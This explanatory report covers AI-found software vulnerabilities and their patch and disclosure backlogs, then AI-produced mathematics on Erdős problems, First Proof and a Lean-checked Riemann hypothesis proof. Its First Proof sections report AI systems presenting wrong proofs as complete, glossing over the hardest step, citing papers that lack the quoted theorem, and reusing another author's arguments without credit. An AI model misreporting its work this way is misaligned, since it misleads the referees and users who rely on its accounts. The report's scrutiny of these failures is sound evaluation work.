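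A second queue has formed between review and reporting. The firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has reported after their review. Some are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic says many real bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It has sent 63% of its reports without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked it to.

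The third queue is in the projects themselves. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May 2026 post to a security mailing list, relayed the first totals, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

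Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched flaws by 23. At that rate of patching, the existing backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear. This forecast is probably too pessimistic, because patches lag behind reports and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Still, in May the company said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

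### Why so few fixes

The three sets of results differ widely in how many flaws the maintainers had fixed.

| | Reports sent | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's kernel reports | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Anthropic, all projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The pilot's suggested fixes probably helped, but its choice of projects may have too. It picked six with some funding, while Anthropic wrote to 680, some of which may have had nobody free to answer. The volume of reports is a weaker explanation, since the pilot sent an average of 16 or 17 per project and Anthropic seven or eight, though a few projects could have received far more than the average.

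Different definitions of "fixed" may also account for part of the gap. Anthropic's main page describes a patched flaw as one for which the maintainers have released a fix. By that standard, the pilot's figure is 14 of 99, or 14%, only slightly above Anthropic's 12%. However, the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has landed, which usually means it is in the project's code but not necessarily in a release. If Anthropic counts that way, the pilot's comparable figure is 56%.

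The low patch rate has also made some people doubt the findings. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noted that the dashboard listed 27 fixed flaws while Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 advisories. One flaw that Anthropic had publicised, CVE-2026-4747, was missing from the dashboard.

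Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has rewritten the finding. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the missing CVE was on the public list. The hashes show only that Anthropic kept to its original description, so they don't show whether the thousands of hidden findings are valid. The best public evidence of that is the firms' confirmation rate and, as Anthropic says, the number of patches.

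### Disagreement about severity

A project with 50 real flaws and time to fix 10 needs to know which 10 matter most, and the models' own ratings are a poor guide. By late May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that they confirmed more than 90% as real. But according to a summary on the website anti abuse, the reviewers judged only about 1,094 (62% of those assessed) to be high or critical, so the model had overrated roughly three in ten of the real flaws.

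The curl team found the same tendency in its batch from OSS Scanner. A model can detect that code mishandles certain data, but it is less likely to determine whether users ever feed untrusted data to that code, or whether the documentation warns against doing so. The outside firms may not know either, which is why the dashboard records separate ratings by the model, the firm and the maintainer. The maintainer's rating usually appears only with a published advisory, long after the project has had to decide what to fix first.

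In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Pogorelec reports that security testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, covering 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's reports were now as good as human ones and sometimes better, and that engineers could verify a finding right away if it came with a working demonstration.

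The service still gives the first check back to the maintainers, because it sends them findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic warns that the reports may overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Maintainers can reduce these errors by stating in advance which inputs could come from an attacker and how they rate severity. They can also pause the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified high and critical reports. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need someone else to check the findings.

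### The same flaw, several times

When many people run similar models on the same code, they tend to find the same flaws. Two reports may describe different symptoms of one mistake. For example, two files might crash the program in different places, and a maintainer has to trace both crashes to their cause before discovering that one fix deals with them. A duplicate can therefore take almost as much work to assess as a new finding.

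Even a single company has trouble avoiding duplicate reports. In November, three of the totals on Anthropic's dashboard fell, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic explained that many of the reported findings had duplicated other findings of its own, and that it had also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. By then the maintainers had received the duplicates.

Private reporting makes the problem worse, because people who find a flaw can't see whether somebody else has reported it. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that more repositories are opening a private channel and that researchers are using it at record scale. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a post on a personal blog, recommends making reporting channels public and gives the Linux kernel as an example. It also recommends refusing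 reports that lack a reproducer, meaning an input or program that triggers the fault. The post praises the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman for sending fixes instead of more reports when he uses AI to look for bugs.

Another approach keeps reports private but puts a clearing house between the finders and the maintainers. In June 2026 two dozen companies, led by the software supplier Chainguard, formed a coalition called Athena to remove duplicate reports and send the rest to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) says Athena had already processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. The Linux Foundation started a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared team to respond to security incidents.

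Two dozen companies can now send one report instead of each sending their own. But two coalitions, Anthropic, Microsoft and thousands of individuals still report separately, so a maintainer can receive several reports of the same flaw. Athena's patches probably help more. Four patches per project are manageable to review, although the maintainers still have to decide whether each one is right.

### What an embargo protects

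A finder who reports a flaw privately normally agrees to say nothing until users can get a fix. This period is called an embargo. It usually has a deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. Without a deadline, a project could ignore a report forever while its users remained at risk.

A 90-day deadline before publication is generous for one flaw, but much less so for a large batch. Suppose a project can fix two flaws a week and receives 60 reports on the same day. It will have fixed about 25 by the deadline, and the finder may then publish the other 35. Anthropic sets no such deadline for unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner. If Anthropic later validates a finding through its normal process, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers.

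Waiting also carries a risk while everyone keeps the secret, because somebody else may find the flaw. If the chance of this is r in any month, the chance that at least one other person has found it after m months is

chance found = 1 − (1 − r)^m

If r is 1%, this comes to 3% after three months and 11% after a year; if r is 5%, it comes to 14% and 46%. Nobody knows the true value of r, and it surely varies from flaw to flaw. The duplicates suggest that AI tools have raised it, since whatever leads two honest researchers to the same flaw could also lead an attacker to it. A longer queue for fixes also increases m.

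Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks this has removed most of the reason for treating vulnerability reports differently from other bug reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that maintainers owed reporters a prompt answer because reporters offered rare insight and kept quiet about what they found. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models as reporters, and attackers no longer need to wait for a public announcement. He concludes that the work has shifted to deciding which findings are real, fixing them quickly and preventing new vulnerabilities.

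Valsorda's argument about raw findings is persuasive. But he adds that attackers probably have as much trouble as defenders telling real flaws from false ones, and this is a reason to keep some reports private. A confirmed report with instructions for reproducing the fault would save attackers that work. Secrecy is most useful for severe, confirmed flaws and least useful for unchecked output that anyone could generate in an afternoon. Curl's decision in October to keep HIGH and CRITICAL reports private and make the rest public fits this reasoning well.

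### From a fix to the user

An embargo can fail even after maintainers have written a fix, because open source projects develop in public and the fix is often visible before it is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves projects much less time to publish a release. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes had not been released by mid-November. Any already in the public code could have served as clues.

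Some fixes never reach the version that people use. Many projects maintain older versions alongside the newest code, and somebody has to copy each security fix into them, a process called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Bressers talks to a researcher who looks for fixes in a project's main code that are missing from a released version. This search used to be very hard but is now very easy, including for attackers. A project that rushes through a long list of fixes is presumably more likely to leave such gaps, so a count of merged fixes overstates how well users are protected.

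Users also have a queue. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 new CVE records in 2026 up to 29 October, 125% more than at the same date in 2025. The total for the year should reach about 100,000, the most ever. Anthropic's programme accounts for only 230 CVE records, about a quarter of one percent, so the catalogue would have grown almost as fast without it.

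The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. It already had a backlog in 2024, when there were fewer than half as many records. A record without these additions is harder for an automatic scanner to match to the software on a company's computers, so the company may not notice a flaw even when it has a CVE number and a fix.

The people who issue CVE numbers are also short of time. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, issues CVE numbers for them, largely through volunteers. Following curl's example, its team stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, except watching for emergencies. Express, one of the six projects in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, joined the break. There were no emergencies, and slightly fewer reports came in than usual. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*,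 writes that the team published no CVE records during the break. September was still its busiest month so far, with 34 records published before the 17th.

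## AI solutions to Erdős problems, checked by mathematicians

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand problems. Some are famous, and specialists have worked on them for decades. Others were so obscure that hardly anyone remembered them until 2023, when Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website. AI companies then started testing their models on the list. Like open source maintainers, Bloom and the volunteers on the site's forum ended up checking claims produced by other people's AI models.

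Each problem has a page with its statement, a status such as "open" or "solved", and a discussion thread. People interested in a claim read the proof, look for earlier papers, or argue about what Erdős meant. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" means little more than that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems were marked open.

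### Correct, but already published

That month Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had instead found published papers that already solved them. Bloom, who hadn't known about those papers, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

The finds were still useful, and OpenAI could accurately have announced them as a successful literature search. Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 also found partial progress on ten other problems in the existing literature and helped correct a misprint in the statement of problem 1041. Anyone could check a result found in the literature by opening the paper.

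The solutions behind Weil's claim were correct but not new, so refuting it didn't require finding a mathematical error. Novelty needs a separate check, which has no definite end. One earlier paper shows that a solution isn't new, but a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely that no such paper exists. A proof assistant can't help, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the episode drew much more attention to the site. More AI-assisted solutions followed. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track them, and it serves as the community's record of AI's contributions to each problem.

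### Seven hundred problems in a week

Feng and colleagues ran their own, much larger test from 2 to 9 December 2025. They gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks each proposed proof, written in ordinary mathematical language, for mistakes. The team couldn't have read 700 answers, so it examined only those the verifier passed.

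| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The paper lists 18 of its authors as mathematical contributors, from Google DeepMind and universities including Seoul National University, Stanford and Cambridge. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant areas. They first went through the 212 answers quickly, accepting that they would misjudge some, and narrowed them to 27. A smaller group of specialists then studied those carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

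More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong, although the verifier had passed them all. Even a perfect check of the proofs would have passed the 63 correct answers, but only 13 of these (21%) addressed the question Erdős had in mind, and four (6%) were apparently new. In the 50 that missed the intended question, Aletheia had often used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

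In Problem 654, a lot depends on one condition. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must lie at nearly n different distances from the others. Aletheia's answer was no, based on a set of n = 4m points. Half are on the vertical axis, at heights such as 3¹⁰ and −3¹⁰, and half are on the horizontal axis, at positions such as 2¹⁰ and −2¹⁰.

A circle meets each axis at most twice, so four of these points could share a circle only if a product of powers of 3 equalled a product of powers of 2, which is impossible here. Each point has at most 2m − 1 different distances to the others on its own axis. The 2m points on the other axis form mirror-image pairs, with both points in a pair equally far from the given point, so they add at most m more distances. The total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n.

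Aletheia's set of points answers the question as the site stated it. But Erdős had elsewhere also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's points lie on just two lines. Aletheia attempted this stricter version too, but its answer was wrong. The team counted the problem as partly solved.

Mathematicians also disagreed about what counts as a correct proof. Five of them graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational. An important step relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four graders accepted this and one thought it too loose. They couldn't agree after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run.

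The search for earlier solutions was the longest and hardest part of the work. It reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to four, in every case because an earlier solution was found in the literature, not because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, still gives an intermediate count of five new solutions and eight known ones. The count of four dates from 5 February 2026, eight weeks after a one-week run.

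Some of the earlier solutions were in places where few people would look. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising that it was an Erdős problem. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. By then, a combination of other AI systems had independently found the same simple counterexample as Aletheia.

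Feng and colleagues think humans may well have found the four remaining solutions too, but not considered them worth publishing. Their experts think none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting the source. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the four solutions it appeared to have rediscovered, and found none. However, the model could have absorbed the ideas in training without the logs showing it.

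Jiang and colleagues caution against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Some of the 488 answers that the verifier rejected may have been right. For anyone planning a similar effort, 13 out of 200 is the more useful figure because it shows how much people had to read for each relevant answer.

### Problem 728, from announcement to acceptance

Problem 728 is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that it became the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI on its own. Reaching that point took three days and two proofs.

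On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto, who also worked on the Aletheia study, announced a proof on the problem's thread. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. But the site's statement of the problem was vague, and Barreto's version was only one possible reading. Even with a Lean proof, forum members had to discuss what Erdős had probably intended, and they decided to call the proof a partial result.

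The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument also covered the version the forum had settled on. The answer was yes, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version. Some people thought a human had supplied a mathematical idea, so the AI had not solved the problem alone. Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for him.

A forum member known as KoishiChan then looked for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to other problems that AI had supposedly solved, so this was fairly good evidence that the solution was new.

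The proof was still hard for people to read. Another volunteer, Boris Alexeev, ran Aristotle again to simplify it. Sothanaphan then used ChatGPT to help translate the result into ordinary mathematics and checked everything by hand. In the readable version, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The problem then becomes whether the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

For any prime p, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, if m is 3, adding 11 and 11 in binary takes two carries, and C(6, 3) is 20, which is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof therefore requires a value of m that produces many carries for every relevant prime. Counting the values between M and 2M that fail shows that, for large M, at least one value in the range must work, and k can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

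Once people could follow the argument, they could see how it related to earlier work. Members of the forum wrote to Carl Pomerance, who had published a paper on a similar question in 2015. He replied on 11 January that his own method, together with a lemma identical to one in the AI proof, should give much the same result. He then wrote a note that carried out this approach and obtained slightly stronger bounds. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 that week, and both turned out to need only modifications of the same argument.

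So the solution was new, but an expert with the right background could have found it fairly easily. Neither Lean nor the literature search could establish how easy it was to find. The person who knew the subject best had to judge that from a readable account of the solution.

### First Proof and the look of a wrong proof

Erdős problems make awkward tests because there is no known answer to compare with, and an answer may already exist without anyone having noticed it. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians began in February 2026, avoids both difficulties by using questions from mathematicians' own research that they have answered but not published.

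For the first round, the organisers released ten questions and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own trials, leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI then posted ten attempts by an unreleased model and initially thought six were probably correct. It withdrew its claim for one of the six in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), after outsiders analysed the proof. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry, and for some problems they had chosen the best of several attempts. Aletheia did about as well, with six solutions that a majority of assessors accepted, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

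The organisers did not formally grade that round. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, so for the second round they ran every system themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Two or three referees read each anonymous submission. They could pass a proof with small errors only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the errors without another review.

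| System | Submitted | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Overall, 17 of the 39 submissions (44%) passed. Technical faults had corrupted parts of the Momus run, so its score probably understates what it could do. The referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 stayed for both, they spent a total of 60 working days on the 39 submissions, or about a day and a half on each. No submission was longer than 12 pages, and the organisers had invited experts in the field of each problem, so ordinary papers could easily take longer to check.

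The wrong proofs often looked like good ones. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the AI systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and then pass quickly over the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain it. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. That paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT quoted was essentially the statement it had to prove.

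Another ChatGPT error was much harder to see. The problem was to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof and correctly identified the key point, but there it cited a known result as holding everywhere. The result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it may fail on a negligible set of exceptions, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake.

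Some systems were more candid. ProofCouncil stated that it had only partly solved Guth's problem, and Moonshot acknowledged a gap in its answer about the random process. An OpenAI researcher supplied ChatGPT's prompt, which told it to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This instruction may have made it more likely to hide gaps, so the tone of its proofs is weak evidence of how it would behave if a user invited it to say when it was stuck.

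Correct proofs could have serious problems too. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his recent proof of a related theorem. Two of them reused his arguments, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. A journal would probably have rejected a human author for this, but First Proof passed the submissions because the mathematics was right.

The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises a system's expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

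Siege, a system from Anthropic, responded to the new scoring by declining five problems. It got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). This halved the referees' work on Siege, a substantial saving when each proof takes a day and a half to check. But other systems solved all five problems it declined, so a community that relied on Siege alone would have learned nothing about them.

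### The unit-distance conjecture and larger batches

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, number 90 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems. Experts had not neglected this problem, while those AI had solved before that spring could reasonably be described as neglected.

The conjecture concerns n points in the plane and the number of pairs exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and more precisely that for some constant C the number never exceeds

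n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. To disprove the conjecture, a proof must show that no constant C is large enough, by supplying arrangements that eventually exceed the bound for every C. A computer can't settle the claim just by counting pairs in a few clever arrangements, because a larger C would allow for them.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this result and the solutions to problems 146 and 183 a watershed for AI in mathematical research. All three problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them. A forgotten earlier solution is therefore less likely, and novelty is much easier to check than it was for most of Aletheia's answers.

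*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI checker that found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the famous unit distance problem. The main conclusions held up, but even a paper with a correct main result needs careful reading to find and fix any errors.

OpenAI later released solutions in batches. On 1 August it released solutions to ten problems, all with Lean proofs. In October it released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

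About 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining papers, roughly 216, depended on human readers. If each took a day and a half, as at First Proof, checking them all would take about 324 days of expert time, and only the small number of people who know a paper's subject could referee it.

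### Fixing the problems and the budget in advance

It is hard to judge a system's capability from an announcement of solved problems if the failures stay private. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes a claim that hardly anyone could dispute: some AI tools will do some research tasks, in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Most of the disagreement is about these specifics, which company announcements often omit.

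Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their FrontierMath Erdős test to fill them in. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this test he picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most 300 dollars and 72 hours.

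A model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It worked without human help or internet access, though it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then compared the model's theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, checked that the definitions behind it were unaltered, and rejected proofs with extra assumptions. This prevents a model from passing by proving an easier statement that resembles the problem.

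GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra's full run cost about 20,000 dollars, or 10,000 per solution. Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because they had metered Astra's spending at about half the real price, and the attempt had actually cost 405 dollars. A company choosing which results to announce would almost certainly have included this one, since problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem on the list.

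In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures, including the original two. These attempts and the main run together cost over $220,000, most of it spent on attempts that failed. The five solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so readers who saw only those would have greatly underestimated the total cost.

The design also removes most of the work of checking correctness, since no referee had to read the 66 failures. But people still had to check that the Lean statements matched what Erdős meant. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the 68 for a public collection, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that an AI pipeline translated.

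In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements from the same collection. It resolved nine, taken from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously solved. In another, the answer depended on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, and the statement is still open under a third.

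Requiring formal proofs also makes the task harder for the models. If an argument relies on a well-known theorem that isn't yet in Lean's library, the model has to prove that theorem too, within its spending limit. The score of two may therefore understate how many of the problems Astra could have solved with ordinary written proofs.

The last part of the work is to understand the solutions. Problem 1 is about how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection of them must have a different sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on, have this property, and the largest of the first n is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that one can't improve on this by more than some fixed factor. Astra showed that one can improve on it by any factor, by constructing suitable grids of fractions. Bloom found the proof easier to understand in terms of lattices, which are regular arrays of points in space,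 and he put a sketch on the site. He and Adamczewski regard such sketches as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

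## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the price of machine-checked mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, in 175,187 files with almost no comments, but no paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

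Referees could not have checked the proof by reading it. In the note, Alpöge put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. First Proof's referees took about a day and a half to check at most 12 pages. At that pace, one person would need at least 7,500 working days, or more than thirty years, to check 60,000 pages.

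### The hypothesis and the proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral predicts how many there are up to any given size. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the formula can be off. For any x of at least 2,657, it implies that the error is less than

√x × log x ÷ 8π

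At a trillion, this comes to about 1.1 million.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending this function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function has what are called trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Thousands of published results assume it, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

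Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, just as zeta is used to study all primes. The proof doesn't cover the larger families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Stepanov built polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 1. Differentiating a polynomial reveals the multiplicity of its zeros, but nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge found a promising setting,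 and Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a short Lean theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
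    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces four natural numbers, a, b, m and n, and assumes that a = 2m (`ha`) and b = 2n (`hb`). The conclusion is that a + b = 2(m + n). The last line is the proof. Lean replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a previously proved theorem. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, so the proof is finished.

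Lean turns these instructions into a proof term, a single expression that spells out every step. Every expression in Lean has a type, much as a spreadsheet cell may hold a number or a date. The statement of a theorem is also a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. To check a proof, a fairly small program called the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. The tools that build the proof term can be enormous, full of bugs or controlled by an AI, because the kernel should reject anything that doesn't follow from the rules.

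Most proofs also use a library. Mathlib, the main one, has about 2.5 million lines of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. Proofs ultimately rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three axioms are standard, but an author can add others. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which Lean allows with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption a theorem relies on, including any "sorry".

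### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean. Eight days before Alpöge's release, he published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-generated Lean code, on his blog, Xena. He asks whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The maintainers used his questions as their criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities.

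The statement was already in Mathlib:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one and the definition excludes that point. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the work behind the definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They had no proof of the hypothesis to promote, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted their work.

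After the release, volunteers reread the definitions and tested the theorem by using it. Combined with an existing piece of formal mathematics, it yields Robin's inequality, a known equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality states that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. A garbled definition of the hypothesis would be unlikely to lead to such a concrete and familiar result.

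Compiling the code mainly required a big enough computer. It took 21 hours on a powerful rented server (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). Dozens of people reported success, and all obtained the same export, a plain file containing the finished proof. Earlier in the year, Buzzard had run out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran the checks independently of Anthropic, Rubinstein on his university's servers.

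Code that compiles may still prove the wrong statement. A file could contain its own definition of zeta that makes the hypothesis trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools compared this statement with the one in Alpöge's theorem. One was Comparator, which the developers of Lean launched in June 2026 to judge proofs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code safely. The statements matched exactly. The proof's copy of Mathlib was also byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

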